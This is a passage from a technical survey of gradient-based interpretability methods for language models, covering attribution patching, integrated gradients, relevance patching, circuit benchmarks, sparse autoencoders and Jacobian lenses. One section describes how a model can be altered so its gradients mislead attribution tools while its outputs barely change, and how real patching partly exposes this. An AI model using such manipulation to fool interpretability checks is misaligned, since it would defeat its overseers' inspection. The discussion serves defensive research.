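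Every replacement takes a forward pass. In GPT-2 XL, patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Patching single neurons takes far more passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B.

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, uses the first-order estimate instead:

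change in target ≈ (h_other − h)·g

Here g is the gradient of the target at h. Two forward passes give the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every activation. Nanda counts the backward pass as two forward passes, so the GPT-2 XL experiment takes about 30,000 times less computation.

If h_other is zero, the estimate becomes −g·h, so the product of gradient and activation, g·h, estimates how much the target would fall if the activation were set to zero. This product is always zero at the final residual vector, as shown earlier, so it cannot be used to estimate importance there.

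The estimate works in the one-neuron example. The neuron's output is 1, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is 0.288, so setting the output to zero should change the loss by −0.288. Doing so moves h from (0, 1) to (0, 0.5) and actually changes the loss by −0.257. The estimate is 12% too large in magnitude because the slope becomes shallower as the output falls.

Because the estimate is linear, a head's score over a whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers don't add in this way, because patching an early head also changes what later heads compute.

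Even exact patching results need careful interpretation. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If both heads are necessary, corrupting one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. GPT-2 Small also has backup heads, which take over when certain earlier heads stop working, so patching an important head may have little effect. Nanda notes that the linear estimate can still flag such a head because it doesn't capture the compensation properly, so the estimate's error is helpful in this case.

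### Where the estimate fails

**Saturation.** Replacing the confident hidden state (5, 0) in the three-token model with zeros raises the loss by 1.09. The gradient estimate is only 0.034, because the softmax is nearly flat at (5, 0) and much steeper closer to zero. If the target is the logit of a minus the logit of b instead of the loss, the estimate is exact, because that difference is linear in the hidden state.

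The softmax inside attention causes the same problem. Take the earlier head with attention weights (0.999, 0.001) and e = (1, −1), and suppose a query from the other prompt reverses the weights. The difference between the two scaled scores then changes by 13.8, and the score gradient is 0.002, so the estimated effect is −0.028. Multiplying the actual change in the weights by e instead gives −1.996.

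An activation can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small relative error in one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If a linear estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

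Replacing the final residual vector h = (1, 1) with (−1, −1) raises the loss by 1.48, but the gradient estimate of this change is zero, because the normalization layer's backward pass removes the part of the gradient along the activation. Treating the layer's denominator as a constant in the backward pass gives an estimate of 0.25. The denominator is the same for both vectors, so the remaining error comes entirely from the softmax.

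Nanda compared estimated patch effects with the effects of real patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. They agreed well for head outputs, queries, keys, values, attention patterns and most layer outputs, but badly for whole residual vectors and the first MLP layer. A residual vector contains nearly everything the model has computed at that token, so replacing it is a large change that also passes through every later layer norm. Nanda suggests that the first MLP layer acts as an extension of the token embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so points on a straight line between two embeddings may not be meaningful inputs.

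*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the source of the error can't be identified from the component being patched, for instance from the curve of a neuron's activation function. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger than a neuron's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature gave errors of over 750%.

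### Averaging the gradient along a path

The obvious repair for saturation is to measure the slope in more than one place. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for a network's inputs, replaces g with its average ḡ over m points on the straight line from h to h_other:

change in target ≈ (h_other − h)·ḡ

As m grows, this estimate approaches the exact effect of the patch, provided the path changes only the patched activation. With five evenly spaced points, the estimate for the saturated hidden state rises from 0.034 to 1.06, close to the true 1.09. For the single neuron, one gradient taken halfway along the path matches the true effect to three decimal places.

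The difficulty is that each activation needs its own path. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two compromises, one of which moves the activations themselves between their two values. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of passes this requires grows with the number of steps times the number of layers, so five steps in a 32-layer model require about 160 passes.

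The other compromise moves the input embeddings in even steps and records the gradient at every activation at each step, which takes only five passes. But an internal activation may change unevenly even when the embeddings change evenly. Averaging its gradients and then multiplying by its total change is therefore only approximately correct, as Arora and colleagues point out. An older method, conductance, avoids this problem by multiplying each gradient by the activation's change in that step, but recent benchmarks don't use it.

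### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = h_other − h and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the target with respect to h, their estimate is

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Computing Hδ requires a second backward pass, through the gradient calculation, but doesn't require building H. For the single neuron, the correction changes the estimate from −0.288 to −0.258. For the saturated hidden state, it raises the estimate from 0.034 to only 0.12, because the curvature is also small where the softmax is flat. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives an estimate of 0.98.

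The table shows some of their results for attention heads and other components. The error is averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, 1 step | Corrected, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
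| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

Both repairs work very well on IOI in GPT-2 but barely help on factual prompts. This is strange because either method should reach the true effect of patching one component if it takes enough steps. The factual prompts might need more steps if the target changes abruptly along the path. On IOI in Pythia-410M, however, more computation did not reduce the error of integrated gradients, which was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.8% with about four times the computation. The estimates and the reference patches may not measure exactly the same change in that case.

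The corrections also make attribution patching less efficient, since they need separate passes for every head, so Zhang and Wang apply them selectively. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. It is 0.11 for the single neuron, where the estimate is good, and 2.5 for the saturated hidden state. Correcting only components with high scores gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its high score led to a correction, which moved it up to 12th.

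The score misses few bad estimates but raises many false alarms. At a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, it flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, makes two targeted repairs. The first recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched query or key, then uses the gradient for everything after it. For a query at position t, the estimate is

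Σ_s (A_patched(t,s) − A(t,s))·e(t,s)

where e(t,s) is the derivative of the target with respect to the attention weight. In the example of the reversed weights, this gives −1.996 instead of −0.028. The repair takes less computation than two forward passes for all queries and keys together.

The second repair, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the activation with a direct effect of 1.00 is in a 32-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the activation's own layer gives zero, and the other 30 passes give 0.01 each. The final score is 0.042, which is still below the true effect of 0.10 but about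 four times the original estimate, so the activation is much less likely to be overlooked.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes each method needed to find the most important components, including the passes used to check each candidate with a real patch. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that used no gradients, such as patching random groups of components. On a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, the attention repair accounted for most of the improvement over plain attribution patching in finding important queries, keys and other parts of attention heads.

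GradDrop's benefit was less consistent. It recovered three neurons whose effects plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain it. Averaging over many prompts also reduced the benefit, since effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs for a single pair of prompts, only the attention repair for heads over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons. For neurons, they take the gradient after the activation function, which removes one nonlinearity from the path.

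### From components to connections

A circuit is a small part of a model that is responsible for some behaviour. Describing one requires knowing which components pass information to each other as well as which ones matter. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, scores a connection from component u to a later component v:

(h_u,other − h_u)·g_v

Here h_u is the output of u, and g_v is the part of the gradient at the residual stream that is backpropagated through v. This works because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the change in u's output is also u's contribution to the change in v's input. The same two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection.

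Hanna and colleagues combined edge attribution with integrated gradients in 2024. Their version averages g_v over m points between the two prompts' embeddings, which *MINAR* (2026) notes takes m times as long. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant whose target is the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, so it doesn't require picking two answer tokens to compare. Plain edge attribution can't use this target because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so all its gradients in the original run are zero.

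### Relevance patching

Instead of taking more gradients, relevance patching changes how the backward pass treats each nonlinear step. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace g with a vector ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods for explaining predictions:

change in target ≈ (h_other − h)·ρ

To compute ρ, the backward pass treats each norm's denominator as a constant. For an activation function such as SiLU(a) = a·σ(a), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), it also treats σ(a) as a constant. At a = −1.28 the slope of SiLU is zero, so an ordinary backward pass sends no gradient through it, although the output is −0.28. Relevance patching replaces the slope with σ(−1.28) = 0.22, and −1.28 × 0.22 recovers the output. In gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the same input, the method also halves the gradient,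 because gradient times activation would otherwise count the product twice. The procedure still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The table shows the correlation between estimated and real patching effects over 100 IOI prompts. The left number in each cell is for attribution patching and the right one for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
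|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

The gains are largest in the residual stream and the MLPs of GPT-2, where Nanda found attribution patching weakest. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, relevance patching is better than attribution patching everywhere but still not very accurate. The test also covers only one task.

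Arora and colleagues used relevance patching to find circuits of individual neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost completely. Relevance patching did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten. They also held the attention weights constant, a rule that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe but did not use in their experiments. With this rule, no gradient reaches the queries and keys, so a component that only affects where a later head attends would get a score of zero.

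### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Mueller and colleagues, compares methods by the circuits they find. It keeps the connections each method scores highest, replaces all others with their values from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. A value of 1 means the preference is as strong as in the full model, and 0 means it is no stronger than when every connection is replaced.

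The benchmark repeats this for circuits of many sizes and computes two scores. CMD is the average distance from 1, so lower is better. CPR is the average value itself, so higher is better, and a circuit can score higher by leaving out components that push the model away from the right answer. The next table shows the published scores averaged over 11 combinations of model and task. The CPR figures come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

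| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.075 | 0.93 |
| With integrated gradients, moving the inputs | 0.068 | 1.56 |
| With integrated gradients, moving the activations | 0.095 | 1.30 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Moving the inputs gives the best average on both measures, but its lead over plain edge attribution in CMD comes from a single case, IOI in Qwen-2.5, where it scored 0.02 and plain edge attribution scored 0.15. Without that case, plain edge attribution is slightly ahead. The lead in CPR is much more consistent, holding in all 11 combinations. Each of the other two methods in the table beat moving the inputs on CPR in only one combination. Circuits built from whole components do badly partly because each component brings in all of its outgoing connections, which makes the circuit large.

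Exact patching of every connection doesn't always find the best circuits. On IOI, it had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, far worse than the gradient-based estimates. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow. They also note that the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. MIB therefore doesn't directly measure how well a gradient estimates the effect of a patch, and a method could estimate those effects perfectly and still find poor circuits.

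None of the newer methods is clearly the best. Arad and colleagues report that averaging the scores of several methods raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43, but CMD stayed at 0.03. On Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found an average CMD of 0.08 for both relevance patching and plain edge attribution, and 0.10 for integrated gradients over the inputs. This comparison slightly favors relevance patching, because they reported only its best variant. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends edge attribution with integrated gradients as the default. It also offers a version that follows a different path to avoid flat regions, which takes about twice as much computation.

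The ranking also depends on what a researcher wants to measure. Zhang and Wang found that the estimates for individual heads from GIM, a method designed for finding circuits, were significantly worse than those from plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. For a first look at a large model, attribution patching followed by real patches of the top candidates is still a strong choice. Integrated gradients seems worth the extra passes when the aim is to find a circuit that performs the task well.

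### Random weights and manipulated gradients

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient-based saliency maps by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and recomputing the maps. Some methods, notably guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. Plain gradient maps did change. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image often still showed the object's outline, because the image does not depend on the weights.

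This criticism applies less to attribution patching, because researchers can check its predictions with real patches. A method that ignored the weights would not match the measured effects across different models. The criticism still applies in part, because the estimate contains the factor h_other − h, so components whose activations change a lot between prompts may rank highly even if their gradients are uninformative. Ranking components by the length of h_other − h alone is a simple control for this. Relevance patching needs closer scrutiny because it alters the backward pass, as guided backpropagation does. Its high correlations with real patches resolve this concern for GPT-2, but only partly for Qwen2-7B.

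The other criticism, which is harder to dismiss, comes from Junlin Wang, Jens Tuyls, Eric Wallace and Sameer Singh. In 2020, they showed that someone can alter a language model so that its gradients point to irrelevant words while its predictions stay almost the same. They did this by merging the model with a second network that had large gradients but almost no influence on the output. This is possible because a small term can have a steep slope. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10.

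Using gradients with respect to internal activations does not protect against the manipulation, because the same backward pass carries the misleading gradient down through the layers. Actually patching the activations does help, because the added term can change the measured effect by at most 0.002 in this example. Patching the top candidates would therefore expose any that rank highly only because of the manipulation. It would not reveal an important component that the manipulation had pushed down the list, since nobody would patch it. Components that rank too low because of ordinary errors from saturation and cancellation would be missed in the same way. Kramár and colleagues' check for missed components is useful in both cases. They patch random groups of the low-ranked components and calculate how large an effect any of them could still have. The calculation assumes that effects roughly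 add up within a group, but it uses no gradients.

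## Using gradients to find features

Attribution methods can only rank the candidates a researcher gives them, and single coordinates of an activation rarely have a clear meaning. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find better candidates. An SAE rewrites an activation as

h = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + ε

Here the v_i are fixed feature directions, the f_i are feature activations (most of them zero on any given text), b is a constant, and ε is the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A standard SAE learns its directions by making ε small, without taking into account how the rest of the model uses h.

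### What reconstruction misses

The first section's example had the activation h = (3, 0.5, 0) and the gradient g = (0, −0.4, 0.3). Suppose an SAE has one feature per coordinate and can keep only one. Keeping the first leaves a squared error of 0.25, and keeping the second leaves 9, so keeping the first gives a better reconstruction. But dropping the second coordinate would raise the loss by about 0.2, while dropping the first has no first-order effect.

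In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to GPT-2's activations and measured the change in loss. The length of the added vector correlated only weakly with that change, and the effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. The first-order estimate from the gradient correlated better, especially in later layers and for small vectors. SAE errors are usually fairly small, so the gradient should help show which of them matter.

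Getting a gradient for each feature is easy. A small increase in f_i moves h along v_i, so by the chain rule

∂L/∂f_i = v_i·g

One backward pass gives the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activation h. One matrix multiplication then gives v_i·g for every feature direction v_i in the dictionary, including inactive ones. The product −f_i(v_i·g), where f_i is the feature's activation, estimates how much the loss would change if the feature were absent.

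*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) describes a problem with using automatic differentiation to compute these gradients when the SAE is inserted into the model. The natural code computes ε as h minus the reconstruction, then adds it back to the reconstruction. ε then cancels any change that f_i makes to the reconstruction, so every feature gets a gradient of zero. Treating ε as a constant fixes this but cuts off part of the gradient to earlier layers. Marks and colleagues restore that part by copying the gradient directly past the SAE.

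### Gradient SAEs

Olmo and colleagues use feature gradients to train the dictionary itself. They start from a TopK SAE, which computes a value z_i for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Their gradient SAE instead keeps the k features with the largest

z_i·(1 + β|v_i·g|)

where g is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The features it keeps retain their values z_i, and training still minimises the reconstruction error, so the gradient only affects which features the SAE uses. Features learn only from texts on which the SAE keeps them. Over many texts, this pushes the dictionary towards directions that affect the loss.

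In the example, the second feature scores higher once β exceeds 12.5. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000, but |v_i·g| averaged only 0.00002 to 0.00003 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, so the gradient term would typically add two or three times z_i. A suitable β therefore depends on the scale of the loss, including whether it is a sum or a mean. When β was too large, both reconstruction and predictions got worse.

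Most of their experiments used that layer, with 15,360 features and about 14 million training tokens. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the activation with its reconstruction and recorded the relative rise in the model's loss. With the same number of active features, the gradient SAE raised the loss slightly less than the TopK SAE, although its reconstruction error was about the same. When k was 32, 34% of the gradient SAE's features were "dead", meaning they almost never activated, compared with 43% for the TopK SAE. The gradient SAE also raised the loss less across GPT-2 models of different sizes, and three human raters found the two kinds of features about equally interpretable.

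The difference is larger in steering. Olmo and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activation and measured how much probability went to the tokens whose unembedding vectors best match that direction. The average gain was more than five times as large for gradient SAEs, and less probability went to other tokens. The strongest features were about equally strong in both dictionaries, but the gradient SAE had fewer features that did nothing.

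A gradient SAE needs a backward pass through the upper part of the model during both training and use. Olmo and colleagues saw no significant increase in training compute on GPT-2 models.

### Does one prediction bias the dictionary?

The loss gradient depends on which token actually came next. Two texts that are identical up to some token have the same activation there, but a gradient SAE may represent it with different features if the texts continue differently. At the end of a prompt, where no next token exists yet, a researcher has to choose a target before computing the gradient.

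This also makes the faithfulness test uneven. The gradient SAE selects features using the gradient of the loss that the test measures, while the TopK SAE has no information about the correct token. The absolute value in the formula limits this advantage because it favours features that raise the loss as much as features that lower it. Even so, the small improvement may come partly from access to the correct token rather than from a better dictionary.

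The steering result has a similar problem. Residual connections carry token vectors from the output gradient down to every layer, so v_i·g tends to be large for directions that resemble token vectors. The steering test then measures a direction's effect on the tokens it resembles. A feature that tracks whether the text is inside a quotation, for example, could score poorly on both measures and still be important. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that better steering of single tokens may not extend to more abstract behaviour.

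When the model makes a confident prediction, the loss gradient is close to zero, so the selection rule becomes plain TopK. The gradient therefore influences the dictionary mainly through tokens that are hard for the model to predict.

Averaging |v_i·g| over several next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions could remove the dependence on the correct answer. End-to-end SAEs, an earlier design, avoid this dependence by training on the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions from the reconstructed activations. In Olmo and colleagues' comparison, end-to-end SAEs had the fewest dead features at most sparsity levels, but raters found their features slightly less interpretable.

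### Edges between features

Once a dictionary exists, gradients can also show how its features affect each other. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, then built circuits whose nodes are features and error terms. They score each node with attribution patching or integrated gradients. For an edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature d, they multiply three numbers:

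(∂T/∂d)·(∂d/∂u)·(u_other − u)

T is the scalar target, such as the difference in log-probability between "is" and "are", and u_other is the value of feature u on a second prompt. If u changes by 1, ∂d/∂u is 0.5 and ∂T/∂d is 2, the edge's estimated effect is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Some of that effect may pass through a third feature. If raising u by 1 raises the third feature by 0.4, and raising the third feature by 1 raises d by 0.5, then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of u's total effect of 0.5 per unit on d is indirect. Marks and colleagues subtract such products for edges between neighbouring residual-stream vectors, which leaves a direct effect of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 here.

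They tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. However, the nodes included error terms, each of which is a whole vector that may contain a lot of unexplained computation. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

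Marks and colleagues also used feature scores to repair a classifier. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. They then removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the rate at which the classifier's answers matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. This is stronger evidence than a graph that looks interpretable, because the edit had the predicted effect on new data.

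### Why attribution graphs freeze attention and norms

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw edges for a single prompt. They replace SAEs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features that imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An error term makes up the difference from the real MLP outputs on the prompt. The edge from feature s to feature t is

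(activation of s) × ∂(pre-activation of t)/∂(activation of s)

where the pre-activation is t's value before its threshold. During the backward pass, Ameisen and colleagues treat attention patterns, norm denominators and the original MLP outputs as constants.

A small example shows why the root mean square in the norm needs to be held constant. Suppose a feature reads the first coordinate of a normalised vector, and the vector before the norm is h = (3, 4). The root mean square r is 3.54, so the pre-activation is 3/3.54 = 0.85. With r held constant, gradient times activation assigns 0.85 to the first coordinate and 0 to the second. An ordinary backward pass assigns them 0.54 and −0.54. As at the final norm, the products from an ordinary backward pass always sum to zero, so the edges into a feature could not add up to its pre-activation.

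Attention causes a similar difficulty because a head multiplies its attention weights by its values, and both depend on earlier features. Holding the attention weights constant makes the head's output linear in the values. The whole path from one feature to the next is then linear, and each feature's pre-activation equals the sum of its incoming edges. In this frozen copy of the model, direct edges avoid the first-order approximation error that affects attribution patching.

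The real model computes its attention patterns, but the graph treats them as frozen, so it shows what a head copied from one token to another but not why the head attended there. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns. A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains the attention patterns themselves in terms of features.

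The transcoder may also compute its outputs differently from the model. Without prompt-specific corrections, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model produced the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore perturbed features in the original model and found effects that agreed with the graphs, with some exceptions. The graphs are also very large. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but often still leaves tens of thousands of edges.

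### A negative result on GPT-2

In a LessWrong post, David describes an attempt to explain ordinary predictions of GPT-2 small with Marks and colleagues' method. The project scored each feature by its activation times the loss gradient, then examined the top feature for the next token on five prompts. The top feature matched the model's prediction on only two of them: a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", the model's top prediction was "hello", but the top feature was about code. Even in the two successful cases, most features further upstream had no clear meaning.

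At least one of the apparent failures may be due to the choice of target. After "Make America Great", the model gave "Again" a probability of 95% and "again" 3%, and the top feature promoted capitalised transition words. With "Again" as the target, the loss gradient mainly reflects the difference between its logit and that of its closest competitor, "again". A capitalisation feature is therefore a sensible result, but it doesn't explain why the model completed the slogan. A different target, such as the difference between the logits of "Again" and an unrelated word, might have given a more useful result.

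David's diagnosis is that separate SAEs approximate the model locally, and these approximations don't combine into an explanation. David credits the clearer circuits that Ameisen and colleagues found to cross-layer transcoders approximating the model across layers. That may be right, but the project didn't run a cross-layer transcoder on the same prompts, and the two methods differ in other ways. Attribution graphs freeze the nonlinear steps. David's formula uses a plain gradient, whereas Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients for their main results because plain gradients underestimated effects in early layers. Ameisen and colleagues also report that single-layer transcoders, or even neurons, can give useful graphs.

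### Training for sparse connections

An SAE can have few active features and still produce a dense graph, if every input feature affects every output feature. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, address this during training. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and they penalise the derivatives between the two sets of features. For active features, the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j is

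J_ij = e_iᵀ J_MLP v_j

where v_j is the input feature's direction, J_MLP is the Jacobian of the MLP, and e_i is the vector that the second SAE uses to detect feature i. The training loss is the sum of the two reconstruction errors and (λ/k²) Σ|J_ij|, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens per batch, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But each SAE has only k active features per token, so with k = 32, at most 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications and no backward passes. On Pythia-70M, training a pair with the penalty took 72 minutes, about 9% longer than the 66 minutes that two ordinary SAEs would take at 33 minutes each.

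In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty made the Jacobians much sparser, while reconstruction got only slightly worse and automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. The Jacobians became far sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, so the sparsity reflects something the models learned. The mapping between active features was also close to linear, so a near-zero derivative usually indicates a weak connection even for larger changes.

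The penalty involves no scalar target, so it avoids the next-token bias of gradient SAEs. For the same reason, it does not distinguish connections that affect the model's answer from those that affect nothing. The method covers only one MLP at a time.

### Are dictionaries necessary?

The chain rule applies equally well to an MLP neuron. If v is the neuron's output vector, v·g is the gradient with respect to its activation, and there is no reconstruction error. The case for dictionaries therefore depends on whether they give smaller or clearer circuits than neurons.

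The large advantage that dictionaries seem to have in Marks and colleagues' comparison, 100 nodes against 1,500 neurons, may depend partly on how they define a neuron. They count any single coordinate of the vectors they study as a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units inside MLPs, and about 100 of those were enough on the same agreement benchmark. They also used a different model and attribution method, so the definition may not explain the whole difference between the two neuron counts.

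Researchers often call neurons uninterpretable because they fire on unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) instead examines what a neuron adds to the output, using J-lens vectors, which are directions computed from averaged Jacobians. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This weakens one of the main reasons for training dictionaries. However, an averaged derivative shows an output vector's usual effect, which may differ from its effect on a given text.

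Evidence on how many neurons a model needs is more mixed. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert MLPs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. With the same limit on the increase in loss, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found across 23 models that larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Both studies chose neurons by the strength of their activations, the same criterion that misleads an ordinary SAE. Choosing them by gradient times activation might show that fewer are enough.

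Even if neurons turn out to be good units for MLPs, the residual stream and attention outputs have no hidden units of this kind. To split those vectors into features, researchers still need another way to find the directions, such as dictionary learning.

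## Reading hidden states with Jacobians

The J-lens vectors that Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons are also directions in the residual stream, one for each vocabulary token. They come from a line of work that uses Jacobians to estimate how a hidden state will affect the output, whereas the logit lens ignores the remaining layers.

### One map per relation

Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built a separate linear map for each kind of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. Let s be the hidden state at the subject, "Miles Davis", and o the later hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". Near an example subject s₀,

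o(s) ≈ o(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + b

where J is the Jacobian of o with respect to s, and b = o(s₀) − Js₀. They averaged over a handful of examples of one relation and applied the resulting map to other subjects.

For most relations, the map predicted the answers of GPT-J, an open model, fairly well. Both the matrix and the constant b were necessary. For the company-CEO relation, however, no linear method tested agreed with GPT-J more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. A single linear map can therefore replace many layers for some facts but not for others, and the only way to find out which is to test the map on new subjects.

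### An exact linear copy of one prediction

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) used matrices to reproduce a model's whole computation on one prompt. An ordinary Jacobian can't do this. For example, suppose a SwiGLU neuron computes SiLU(a)·b, where a and b are the two coordinates of its input x. At x = (1, 2), the output is 0.731 × 2 = 1.462. The gradient is (1.855, 0.731), and its dot product with x is 3.317, more than twice the output.

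Golden treats SiLU(a) as a constant in the backward pass. The gradient is then (0, 0.731), and its product with x is exactly 1.462. Golden does the same for attention weights and norm denominators, which leaves a function that is linear in the token embeddings x_i. The output vector y of the last layer is then

y = Σ_i J_i⁺ x_i

where J_i⁺ is the "detached Jacobian" for token i. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error was about one in a million with 32-bit numbers. The method worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

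This exactness follows from the algebra, so a model with random weights would pass the same test. It also doesn't single out one explanation, because for any nonzero input and any output, infinitely many matrices map the input to the output. In the example, treating everything except the factor a as a constant gives the gradient (1.462, 0), whose product with x is also 1.462. This attributes the whole output to the first coordinate, while the earlier version attributes it to the second.

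The reconstruction is valid only for the input Golden computed it on, so it doesn't predict what happens when a word in that input changes. Like the attribution graphs described earlier, it also holds the attention pattern fixed.

The structure of the matrices is more informative than their exactness. Golden split each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength, and found that a few pairs were much stronger than the rest. In Llama 3.2 3B, which continued the prompt with "most", the strongest output directions corresponded to tokens such as "most" and "one". The input directions often corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", but some had no clear connection to it. To find out whether the model relies on these directions, a researcher would have to change them and rerun the model.

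### Differentiating a whole distribution

Besides the logit of one token, Liu and colleagues use two other targets in *Jacobian Scopes*.

The first, Fisher Scope, measures how each input token affects all the predicted probabilities together. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions has zero gradient when nothing has changed, so they use its second-order term. For a small change δ in the final hidden state, the divergence is about

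½ δᵀFδ, with F = W_Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W_U

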